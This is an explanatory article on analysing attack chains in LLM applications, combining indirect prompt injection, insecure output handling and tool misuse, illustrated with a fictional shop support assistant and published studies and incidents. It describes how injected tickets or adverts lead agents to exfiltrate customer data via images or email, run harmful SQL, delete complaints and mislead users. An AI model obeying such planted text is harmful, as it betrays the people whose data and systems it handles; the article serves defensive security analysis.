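# Analysing attack chains that combine insecure output handling and tool misuse in LLM applications

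## LLM applications, prompt injection and attack chains

An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the reply. It also includes the parts around the model, such as data stores, a display, and often tools, which are functions the model can call through the application, such as a database query, an email or a shell command. Some attacks on these applications exploit a single flaw, but an attack chain exploits several in sequence. Hostile text reaches the model, other software accepts the model's output without checking it, and a tool acts on that output. Each flaw may look minor on its own, so a review that examines components separately can easily miss the chain.

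### How an application assembles its text

Support staff at a fictional online shop use an assistant that reads customer tickets, queries the order database, can send email, and shows its replies in a web console for staff. An employee asks it to go through the open tickets and draft answers. The application combines the developers' instructions, the employee's request and the tickets into one text and sends it to the model. The model may answer at once or request a tool call, such as looking up the orders mentioned in the tickets. If it requests the lookup, the application runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. This makes the assistant an agent, which is an LLM application in which the model chooses tool calls and receives the result of each call before choosing the next.

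The model only returns text, which ordinary software then acts on. The console displays it, the database engine executes it as a query, or the mail server forwards it to whatever address it contains.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) divides the model's input into a trusted prompt from the system's designer and untrusted data, such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool results. Tool results are untrusted even when the shop owns the tool, because an order lookup may return a delivery note that a customer typed.

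### Why instructions and data run together

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, and *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the name to SQL injection, which has the same root problem of mixing trusted and untrusted content. In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the input changes what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's values to the database separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command.

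In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, also note that language models lack this separation, which is a common safety feature in other areas of computer science.

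Developers try to mark the boundary by putting delimiters around the tickets, attaching role labels such as "user" or "tool", and warning the model not to obey what follows. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) helps to explain why the labels are weak. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the label's effect on those activations. The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of a model's own reasoning registered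 as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text, so style outweighed the label. This test used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers found the same pattern in others. Attacks also succeeded more often when the probe showed more confusion about roles. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probe showed the least confusion and 70% where it showed the most.

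David C attributes prompt injection to next-token prediction itself, which leaves little hope that training can fix it, while Ye and colleagues attribute it to how models represent roles, which leaves some hope. Models have become more resistant to these attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives newer figures for Anthropic's Opus 5, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. In September 2026 Anthropic described another model, Mythos 5.1, as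 its most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

Even when injection rarely succeeds, an attacker who can keep trying may eventually get through. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are roughly independent, 200 hostile tickets have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An analyst does better to assume that injection will sometimes work and to examine what the application does next.

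### Direct and indirect injection

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by the attacker's relationship to the victim. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the application later reads. One poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

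Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and their own test applications. They point out that an attacker can leave malicious instructions where a search will find them, email them to someone whose assistant processes the inbox, or trick a user into pasting them. They also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read email, access personal data and send messages. Criminals have since hidden instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

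The same instruction can be a direct injection in one application and an indirect injection in another. If a customer writes it in a support ticket that a shop employee's assistant reads, the injection is indirect because the employee is the one using the assistant. If the customer could type it into a chat window for the same assistant, it would be direct. The distinction matters because a direct attacker gains new access only if the application can do more than its user is permitted to do, while an indirect attacker can use whatever access the victim's application has.

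An injection can fail because models refuse many requests they recognise as harmful. The attacker may then also need a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model past its safety training. Brodt and colleagues observe that injection alone may be enough if the injected text asks for something the model would do in its normal work. A support assistant, for example, normally looks up orders and sends email.

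### The confused deputy

Users could get programs to misuse their permissions long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company also kept its billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

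A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. Users can then pass on only the authority they already have.

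The support assistant is in much the same position as the compiler, because it queries the database and sends email with the shop's authority while reading text from anyone who opens a ticket. David C accepts the comparison with one reservation: programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but an LLM is "inherently confusable", so designers have to limit what it can do. On this view, the impact of an injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. David C also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the shop, an assistant that had just read a customer's ticket could look up only that customer's orders.

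### Sources, sinks and links

Analysts need a few terms to describe how an attack travels through an application:

- A **source** is a point where text an attacker can influence enters the application. The ticket form is a source, and so is the delivery-note field in the order database.
- A **sink** is a component that interprets or acts on text, such as a browser, database engine, shell or tool.
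- A **link** is one step of a chain. It consists of a precondition, a component that trusts something it should not, and the resulting effect.
- An **attack chain** is a sequence of links in which each effect supplies the next precondition.

Faults make up an attack chain only if the effect of each one supplies a precondition for the next. A public ticket form and a console that fetches outside content are both worth noting, but they are a chain only if text submitted through the form can reach the console in a state useful to the attacker.

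Willison's quick check for the risk of data theft is whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The support assistant has all three. The check identifies applications that need a closer look, but further work is needed to find which component trusts something it shouldn't.

### Trusted text and misused tools

Insecure output handling means passing generated text to another component without the checks or encoding that component needs. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, calls it "improper output handling". SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it moved from LLM05:2025 to LLM10:2026. The examples in OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* include a shell that executes the model's text as a command, a browser that interprets it as script,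 and a program that builds a file path from it. In each case, the text can do more than the developer intended. The usual fix is to validate the text or encode it for the receiving component.

Tool misuse is the use of a permitted tool with harmful arguments, in a harmful order or for a purpose its owner did not intend. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* attributes it to unsafe chaining of tools, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs. It can happen even when every component works as designed. For example, a mail server may correctly read an address and deliver customer records to it. Encoding does not prevent this, so the shop needs a rule about who may receive such records.

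A single tool argument can involve both insecure output handling and tool misuse. Suppose the order lookup tool takes a customer's name from the model and pastes it into a database query. A hostile ticket leads the model to supply a "name" that alters the query so that it returns everyone's orders. The tool should have passed the name as a parameter, and the attacker has exploited a lookup that the model was permitted to make. Parameterising the query stops the text from altering it, but the model can still supply another customer's real name and retrieve that person's orders.

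The overlap also appears in one of OWASP's scenarios for improper output handling. A chatbot passes its reply, unchecked, to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. This happens both because the reply wasn't checked and because the extension had permission to shut down.

### Two routes through the support assistant

An attacker opens a ticket with the shop and hides an instruction in it. Both routes start when the model accepts that instruction.

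In the **display route**, the employee has asked for drafts on all the open tickets, so the model's context already contains other customers' names and addresses. The model follows the hidden instruction and writes a reply that includes an external URL with some of those details in it. The console renders the reply as formatted content and automatically fetches the URL, as it would an image, which sends the details to the attacker's server. The attack doesn't require an email tool or a click from the employee.

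In the **tool route**, the hidden instruction leads the model to request far more orders than the ticket requires and then email the results to an outsider. Both steps succeed because the assistant's account can read every order and the email tool can send to any address. Here the shop has also given its assistant excessive agency (LLM06:2025, LLM03:2026), meaning more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs.

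### What an analyst should produce

The analyst's product is an ordered list of links, with the evidence for each, the categories involved and the places where the shop could break the chain. For the support assistant it might look like this:

| Route | Link | Evidence | Category | Possible break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1. The model accepts an instruction from a ticket | The ticket, the full text sent to the model, and its output | Indirect prompt injection | Reduce what the model can reach while it reads tickets |
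| Display | 2. The model puts customer data into an external address | The stored reply | Indirect prompt injection | Keep other customers' data out of the same request |
| Display | 3. The console fetches the address | Network log of the outgoing request | Insecure output handling | Block external addresses in the console |
| Tool | 2. The database returns orders unrelated to the ticket | Tool log with the query and the number of records | Tool misuse, excessive agency | Limit each query to the ticket's customer |
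| Tool | 3. The email tool sends the orders to an outsider | Mail log with recipient and content | Tool misuse, excessive agency | Restrict recipients, or have an employee approve each message |

A model's output varies from run to run, which Brodt and colleagues list as a difference from SQL injection, whose outcome is deterministic. A ticket that worked in the original attack may therefore fail when an investigator replays it, and the failure does not disprove the link. Records from the original run are stronger evidence than a replay. David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He also suggests watching for failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. If no record survives, the analyst should mark the link as inferred.

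A shop can break the attack chain without waiting for a model that resists every injection. Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers had shown were vulnerable to this kind of data theft, and notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the path that let the data out. Each path needs its own fix, though. If the shop blocks external addresses in the console, it closes the display route, but the assistant can still email the order database to a stranger.

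## Finding where generated text is interpreted as code, markup or queries

An analyst looking for insecure output handling has to identify every sink that the model's text can reach. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examined eight long-known classes of web vulnerability as they appear in LLM applications. They concluded that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. Most of the fixes are therefore familiar to web developers, and finding every place that needs them is harder than applying them.

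### Building the inventory

The analyst starts at the code that receives the model's reply and follows the text to every component that displays, executes, stores or forwards it. Tool arguments belong in the inventory too, because the model writes them. For each component, the analyst records three things:

- **The language it interprets.** A browser interprets HTML and a database engine interprets SQL. Components that seem to handle only plain text often interpret something as well, such as a mail program that turns web addresses into links.
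- **The identity it runs under.** This limits the damage. A script in a web page acts with the session of whoever is viewing the page, and a query has the permissions of the database account.
- **The check that stands before it.** The check has to be in ordinary code, between the model and the sink.

For the online shop's support assistant, the inventory might begin like this:

| Consumer | Interprets | Identity | Check found |
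|---|---|---|---|
| Staff console | HTML and Markdown | The signed-in employee | None |
| Order lookup | SQL | A service account that can read every order | None; the tool pastes the customer's name into the query |
| Outgoing email | Addresses, links, HTML | The shop's mail account | Address format only |
| Log viewer | Terminal control characters | A system administrator | None |
| Weekly export | Spreadsheet formulas | The employee who opens the file | None |

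Published checklists are a useful starting point but go out of date. OWASP's *LLM02*, the output-handling entry in its 2023 list, gave two example sinks, the shell and the browser. The 2025 entry added SQL queries, file paths and email templates. In 2026 the entry fell in rank but grew in scope. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it now covers terminals and code editors that interpret control sequences, and also displays that automatically fetch external resources. Another addition is insecure code that assistants write at scale (Respan, 2026). HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* advises testers to trace the response to browsers, databases, log viewers and email templates.

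An instruction in the prompt does not count as a check. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this with TicketOracle, a concert-ticket application they built, whose assistant could fetch any web address from inside the server. An attacker could try server-side request forgery, which here meant making the assistant fetch administrative pages that outsiders cannot reach. In April 2026, they ran ten trials per scenario on each of seven models. With no restrictions, direct requests worked at least once on five models and never on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2.

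The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt, the developers' standing instructions to the model. This blocked every direct request, but an instruction hidden in a stored concert review still made Llama 3.3 70B fetch an administrative page in all ten trials, compared with six out of ten without the list. The researchers had reworded the review to get around the list, so the list itself may not have caused the increase. The trials also took place within a single conversation, so their results are not independent. Even so, the same list worked for six models and failed in every trial for the seventh. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build the address itself from a validated event identifier, and that the network block requests to internal addresses.

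### Browsers

If an application inserts the model's reply into a page as HTML, the browser runs any script the reply contains. This is cross-site scripting, and the script can do whatever the viewer can do on that site. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case that the researcher Johann Rehberger published in 2024. The model in DeepSeek's chat interface produced markup containing a script that could read the user's login token.

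Applications should encode the reply for its position in the page. Encoding replaces special characters with harmless equivalents, so that `<` becomes `&lt;` and the browser displays the character instead of starting a tag. Applications that need formatted replies can convert the model's Markdown to a short list of permitted elements and discard everything else. OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, which the server sends to tell the browser where a page may load scripts, images and other resources from. The policy limits the damage when encoding fails, but doesn't replace it.

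Automatically fetched images carry the data out in the support assistant's display route. They need separate treatment because an image is legitimate markup and contains no script. A developer guide by cloudstreet-dev suggests turning images off, stripping them from the reply, or displaying only those from approved domains and showing other addresses as text. A content security policy can enforce this list of domains, but an approved service that forwards requests reopens the route, as happened in EchoLeak, a 2025 attack chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

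An ordinary link normally leaks data only when someone clicks it, so the application should display the real destination rather than hide it behind friendly text. But if another program fetches the link to build a preview, data can leak without a click, so the analyst should treat the link like an image.

### Databases

Applications let models query databases in two ways, and each needs its own protection. In the safer design, a developer writes the query and the model supplies only a value, such as a customer's name. Parameterisation protects this design because it stops the value from changing the query.

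In the other design, the model writes the whole query. Parameterisation cannot protect this design because there is no fixed query to preserve. A command to list every user, for example, is valid SQL and contains no injected value. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for all database operations involving model output, but they would not stop one of its own scenarios, in which a user asks a chatbot to delete every table. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call prepared statements, the usual form of parameterisation, insufficient in this case. They recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables and columns, and a parser that checks the structure of each query and rejects destructive operations.

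Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) studied this problem early on in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They worked with LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications, and built a job-listings site with a chatbot. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 to turn each question into SQL, ran the query, and returned the results to the model so that it could phrase an answer. Its database account could read and change every table. The researchers chose this weak setup to test how well the model would work as the only safeguard.

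They selected seven attacks and ran each one 30 times, on a version of the chatbot that could run one query per question and on an agent that could run several:

- **Three attacks on LangChain's default prompt.** These needed no trickery. The researchers asked the chatbot to delete a table, change a record and list all users, and it did.
- **Two direct attacks on a stricter prompt.** The researchers added instructions that forbade changes to the database or access to other users' data. These stopped simple requests, but more elaborate ones got past them.
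- **Two indirect attacks through a job advertisement.** In one, text in the advertisement led the chatbot to tell other users that there were no jobs. In the other, it led the agent to replace a user's email address, which would let an attacker take over the account, and then to answer the original question as if nothing had happened.

The email attack needed several queries, so it could run only on the agent. Every attack succeeded in every trial on the versions where it could run, except that the false answer worked on the agent only 60% of the time. The researchers then repeated the attacks with other models, seven in all. Five could run both versions reliably, and the direct attacks on the stricter prompt worked against all five. GPT-4 was the most resistant, and the email attack failed on it.

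Pedro and colleagues also tested four defences, this time on a bookshop application. A read-only database account stopped the four attacks that changed data. Rewriting each query to access only the current user's rows stopped the two that read other people's data, and added about two milliseconds. Preloading the user's own data into the prompt stopped the same two, but this takes up prompt space. A second model that screened query results for hidden instructions caught both indirect attacks. Each check took about 0.4 seconds, and an attacker might deceive the second model as well.

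The read-only account and the query rewriting together stopped six of the seven attacks without depending on a model's judgement. The remaining attack, the false answer, involved no harmful query. The chatbot read an advertisement it was allowed to read, and only the second model detected the problem.

The success rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the study's models were already old when it appeared under a new title at a software engineering conference in 2025. When Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar prompts on newer models in 2026, the attacks failed, but the researchers did not try to improve the prompts. The design weakness remains, because a better prompt could still exploit an account that can delete tables.

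### Shells, interpreters, files and templates

A shell, the program that runs typed commands, treats certain characters as the end of one command and the start of another. If a tool builds a command by appending the model's text to a fixed beginning, that text can add a second command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite CVE-2025-5277, a flaw in a server that coding assistants used to run Amazon cloud commands. The security firm Snyk showed that the server would run extra commands attached to a permitted one. An attacker could exploit the flaw without network access to the server by planting an instruction in a code repository.

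The application should hard-code the command and pass the model's values as separate arguments, without using a shell. It still has to validate those values, because many programs treat an argument that starts with a dash as an option. A tool that only needs to list files should accept only a folder from a known list.

Code interpreters pose the same problem as model-written SQL. The model writes the entire program, so there is no fixed code for encoding to protect. The application can only restrict what the program can reach, so the program should run in an isolated environment with no credentials or network access and only the files the task needs.

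Generated file paths can lead outside the permitted folder, where the application may overwrite a settings file or return a private document. Having the application choose the file name itself is safest. If the model must choose it, the application should work out the full path, following any shortcuts or links, and check that it is inside the permitted folder before opening the file.

Template engines fill in pages and emails by evaluating expressions inside a template. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an agent that passed the model's reply to the engine as the template itself, so any expression in the reply ran on the server. The developer should write the template and pass the reply in as a value. For an HTML email, the engine must also encode that value, because a template that is safe on the server can still deliver unsafe markup to the recipient.

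Data parsers can also be sinks. Some XML parsers open files or web addresses that a document refers to, and developers should turn this feature off before parsing anything the model has influenced. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) links OWASP's output-handling category to two general software weaknesses, faulty encoding and unsafe deserialisation. Deserialisation rebuilds a program's objects from stored data, and with some formats this can run code. Generated data should use a plain format such as JSON, and the application should check its fields.

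### Terminals

Terminals display text, but they also act on control characters that change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that unfiltered control sequences can produce fake prompts in a command-line program. An attacker could use a fake prompt to mislead a developer about what the program is about to do.

Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* builds on Leon Derczynski's finding that language models can output terminal control characters. A command-line tool that prints a model's reply unfiltered passes these characters to the terminal. Text from tools carries the same risk. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reports that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding assistant, did not filter them from tool descriptions or outputs. A malicious tool could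 therefore hide part of its description from the person reading it. Programs should remove control characters from untrusted text, or display them as visible symbols, immediately before printing. They can then safely add their own colours.

### Why one "sanitise" step fails

Each sink gives special meaning to different characters, so a single cleaning function can't make a reply safe everywhere, although developers sometimes rely on one. Suppose the support assistant writes, "Dear Ms O'Brien, scratches < 5 mm are not covered." HTML encoding changes the `<` to `&lt;`, which displays correctly in the console but appears as `&lt;` in a plain-text email. The apostrophe has no special meaning in the text of a web page, but it can end a quoted value in SQL. A function that deleted both characters would misspell the customer's name and change the meaning of the policy.

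Even a strict cleaning function would miss some attacks. A web address that carries stolen data can contain only letters, digits and ordinary punctuation, and a model-written query that lists every user contains nothing unusual. Cleaning the model's input would also miss some attacks, because the model can write markup that never appeared in the attacker's text.

The application should store the model's reply unchanged and encode it at each sink, just before use. Guidance from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man also recommends encoding output according to where it will go, and says applications should never execute model output automatically.

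### Sinks that the inventory misses

An inventory that covers only the chat window will miss components that receive the text later, and logs are easy to overlook. OWASP recommends logging model outputs, and investigators need those records, but a log is also a sink if someone reads it in a terminal or a web page. GCVE's *CWE 150* lists CVE-2025-58160, a flaw in the Tracing logging library that let users inject terminal control sequences into logs.

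A messaging service may also fetch every link in a notification to show a preview, so a reply that is harmless in the console can leak data when the shop forwards it to a staff channel. Plain text in the database may become a formula when it is exported to a spreadsheet. Staff consoles deserve particular attention because developers may take less care over pages that only colleagues see, and those colleagues often have more access than customers.

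Small display faults often reveal a missed sink. If a customer's asterisks appear as bold type in the staff console, the console is interpreting Markdown. If a log entry changes colour halfway through, the log viewer is acting on control characters. If a machine that should have no reason to contact the internet sends outgoing requests, it may be loading previews automatically.

The analyst can also trace output in a test system by having the model include a harmless, unique phrase in its reply, then searching databases, log files, exports and sent messages for that phrase. For each place that stores it, the analyst looks for every program that reads from that place. A store that later feeds text back to the model, such as an assistant's memory, also belongs on the list of sources.

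### From a rendered reply to an administrator's account

In a 2026 article, the security company Quarkslab describes how its testers turned an unsafe chat display into control of a client's platform. They began with a low-privileged account and sent the assistant a large number of test prompts, which the application did not limit. One reply contained an image that the page displayed. The testers realised that an image address could carry a patient's medical information to an outside server, and kept looking for something more serious. They found three flaws that fitted together:

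1. **Unsafe rendering.** The page displayed the model's reply as HTML, so a script in the reply ran in the browser. At this point the testers could attack only their own conversation.
2. **A readable session cookie.** The cookie that kept users signed in lacked the HttpOnly setting, which prevents scripts from reading it. The script could now copy the cookie, but still only the testers' own.
3. **A missing ownership check.** Each conversation had a predictable web address, and the server returned it to any signed-in user who asked. This gave the testers a way to put the script in front of somebody else.

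An attacker could plant the script in a conversation and persuade an administrator to open a link to it. The script would then run in the administrator's browser and send the session cookie to the attacker, who could use the platform as that administrator. The chain depended on a person opening the link, but it needed no agent tool because the model only had to write text that a browser would display.

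Quarkslab's testers carried out the attack on the client's live system. The article protects the client by demonstrating it on a laboratory copy, a fictional medical assistant named FailMed AI. The original model was no longer available, so the copy uses a customised model. The demonstration is therefore good evidence of how the three flaws combine, but not of how readily the original model complied.

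Quarkslab's first recommendation was to fix the rendering by treating the model as untrusted and validating and encoding every response. With that fix, the script never runs, no matter who opens the conversation. Hiding the cookie from scripts would have prevented its theft, but a script running in the administrator's browser could still have acted on the platform while the page was open. An ownership check would have blocked this route to the administrator, but an attacker who found another route could still have exploited the unsafe rendering. Quarkslab also recommended that check and a strict content security policy. The client needed the ownership check anyway because without it users could read one another's medical conversations.

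## Finding which tool calls and sequences can do harm

Encoding and parameterised queries don't stop an application from sending a correctly formed email to the wrong person. To find that kind of harm, an analyst has to know what each tool can do, and then what the tools can do together.

### Building the tool inventory

The best starting point is the list of tools that the application sends to the model in a live request. Design documents may omit tools that somebody added later or forgot to remove. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an extension that developers tried out and replaced, but left available to the model. For each tool, the analyst answers six questions:

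- **What does it read?** This includes anything it could read with different arguments, as well as what it normally reads.
- **What does it change?** Side effects count, such as a note that triggers a notification.
- **What does it send, and to whom?** A request to an outside service sends data even if its purpose is to fetch something.
- **Whose credentials does it use?** A tool that acts with a shared service account can reach data that the person using the assistant cannot.
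- **Which arguments does the model control?** An attacker who controls the model's output controls these too. Values that the application fills in itself are safer.
- **Does its result return to the model?** If so, any hostile text in the result can influence the next call.

Suppose the online shop has given its support assistant two more tools. A ticket manager can add notes, close tickets and delete closed ones, and a parcel tracker from an outside supplier reports where a delivery is. The inventory might look like this:

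| Tool | Reads | Changes | Sends outside the shop | Credentials | Model controls | Returns to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | All open tickets | Nothing | Nothing | Support service account | Which tickets | Customers' text |
| Order lookup | Every order | Nothing | Nothing | Database service account | Customer's name | Orders, with delivery notes |
| Email | Nothing | Nothing | Messages to any address | Shop's mail account | Recipient, subject, body | Delivery status |
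| Ticket manager | Nothing | Notes, status, deletion | Notes, if customers can see them | Support service account | Ticket number, action, note | Confirmation |
| Parcel tracker | Supplier's records | Nothing | Tracking number | Shop's account with the supplier | Tracking number | Supplier's text |

The analyst should determine what a tool can do from its code and the permissions of the account it uses, because a tool can often do more than its description suggests. In one of OWASP's examples, an extension meant only to read data connects to the database with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. The analyst can check for this by querying the database for the account's privileges.

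### More agency than the task needs

The inventory also shows where an application has excessive agency, which OWASP traces to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. OWASP's main scenario involves all three. A personal assistant summarises incoming email, but its mail extension can also send messages, its login to the mail service permits sending, and nobody has to approve what it sends. A hostile email leads the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three excesses would stop the forwarding.

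The entry covers damaging actions whatever the cause of the model's error, including a badly written prompt or a hallucination. So if an analyst finds that the order lookup can read every customer's orders, that is a problem even without a way to inject instructions.

ReversingLabs reports that OWASP based three-quarters of its 2026 ranking on practitioners' votes and the rest on incident data, so excessive agency's rise to third place mostly reflects practitioners' concerns. One dissenter, Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argues that restricting an AI system limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps. His argument may justify letting an agent repair software, but it probably doesn't justify letting a support assistant email strangers.

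### Arguments, order, permissions and descriptions

OWASP's separate list for agentic applications includes "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" as ASI02. In *OWASP ASI02*, an article for the AI monitoring company Galileo, Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues write that the entry covers an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but uses a tool unsafely. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, cite Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as an example of ASI02.

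For an analyst, it helps to separate four problems, because each leaves different evidence:

- **Harmful arguments.** A hostile ticket leads the model to send a customer's order details to an address that isn't the customer's. The email tool works correctly, and the mail log shows the wrong recipient.
- **Harmful order.** To protect open complaints, the shop lets the assistant delete only closed tickets. A hostile ticket leads the model to close another customer's complaint and then delete it. Each call obeys the rule, so an investigator has to read the two log entries together.
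- **Excess permission.** The assistant needs one customer's orders to answer a ticket, but the lookup's account can read everyone's. An analyst can find this before any attack by comparing the account's permissions with the task.
- **Misleading tool descriptions.** The model relies on each tool's description to decide when and how to use it. If the parcel tracker's supplier changes the description so that it also asks for the customer's home address, the model may start supplying it. An investigator can prove this only if the shop kept the description that the model received at the time.

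The last problem is easy to overlook because staff may approve a tool once and never read its description again. Trail of Bits found that control characters can hide part of a description in a terminal, so even a careful reader can miss it. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI02 Explained* lists two related cases from 2025: a "tool poisoning" attack involving WhatsApp, and a flaw in the code editor Cursor (CVE-2025-54136).

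Bhavsar and colleagues list seven attack patterns for ASI02, most of which fit these four problems. Altered definitions and tools with deceptively similar names mislead the model about which tool it is calling. Broad access to an interface is excess permission. An internal query followed by an external message is a harmful sequence, as is a series of individually benign calls that security software on the machine fails to flag. Repetition fits less well, because an agent caught in a loop may make the same reasonable call thousands of times. The inventory should therefore also record any limit on how often a tool can run.

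### Why approving tools one at a time misses combinations

Reviewing the order lookup and the email tool separately doesn't cover what happens when the lookup's output becomes the body of an email. A reviewer may reasonably approve the lookup because support staff need to see orders, and the email tool because the shop has to answer its customers.

A Snyk training example, also about a support ticket, describes this problem. The ticket's wording implied that the agent should be quick and thorough, and the agent retrieved all related customer records, which its lookup tool allowed. The records then went into an email drafting tool without any check on whether they were suitable to share outside the company. Each tool behaved correctly, but the system never evaluated their combined effect.

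Sometimes nobody is in a position to test a combination of tools. Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting tools to LLM applications, and Willison objects that it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. Each supplier can test its own tool, but the combination may exist only on one user's computer.

Approving individual calls has the same weakness. An employee will probably approve a request to delete a closed ticket unless the screen also shows that the assistant closed it a minute earlier.

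Tool calls can combine through data or through the state of the system. In the Snyk example, data passed from one tool to the next, so an analyst could have found the chain by following the customer records. Closing a complaint changes the ticket's status, which makes it possible for a second call to delete it, even though no data passes between the two calls.

Listing every sequence is rarely practical. An agent with 20 tools has 8,420 possible sequences of up to three calls and 64 million of exactly six, even before counting different arguments. It is easier to start from the harm and work backwards:

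1. List the outcomes the owner most wants to prevent, such as customer data leaving the shop, a complaint disappearing or money going to the wrong person.
2. For each outcome, find every tool call that could cause it directly.
3. Work out what that call needs first, whether data from another tool or a change that another call can make.
4. Repeat this for each earlier call until the sequence reaches text that an attacker can influence.
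5. Record any check in ordinary code along the way, and whether it considers earlier calls.

In the case of the missing complaint, the harmful call is the deletion, which requires a closed ticket. The ticket manager can close any ticket, and the model decides which one after reading customers' text. The only check is on the ticket's current status, not on who closed it or when. This gives the analyst a candidate chain, but only a test can show whether the model would follow it.

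### Three conditions for data theft

For data theft, a quicker check is to mark which components of the support assistant meet each of Willison's three conditions. The staff console belongs in the table, even though it is not a tool, because it automatically fetches images.

| Component | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Yes, names and addresses | Yes, customers' messages | No |
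| Order lookup | Yes, every order | Yes, delivery notes | No |
| Email | No | No | Yes, to any address |
| Ticket manager | No | No | Yes, if customers can see notes |
| Parcel tracker | No | Yes, the supplier's text | Yes, to the supplier |
| Staff console | No | No | Yes, through fetched images |

No single component meets all three conditions, but the ticket reader and the email tool together do. Removing the email tool would still leave the display route open. The ticket manager is a less obvious route. If customers can see notes on their own tickets, an attacker could open a ticket and wait for the assistant to write other people's details on it.

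A single product can also meet all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which connects assistants to the code-hosting site. It could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, access private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data. A reviewer who counted it as one tool and looked only for dangerous pairs of tools would have missed this.

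The conditions concern data theft, so an application that doesn't meet them can still be dangerous. If the shop removed every way to send data out, a hostile ticket could still lead the assistant to delete complaints. That attack needs untrusted content and a tool that changes something, but no private data and no way to send it. Similarly, a coding assistant that reads a public repository and runs commands could destroy files on a machine with no internet connection. In the job-site experiment by Pedro and colleagues, the agent replaced a user's email address without sending anything to the attacker.

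A tool call can expose data to an attacker without sending it outside the organisation. In a scenario from Bhavsar and colleagues, someone posing as a new employee asks a bank's agent to copy wealthy clients' records to an internal table for a dashboard. The data stays in the bank's systems, but the attacker can read the table. An analyst should therefore check whether an attacker can read the destination, whether it is internal or external.

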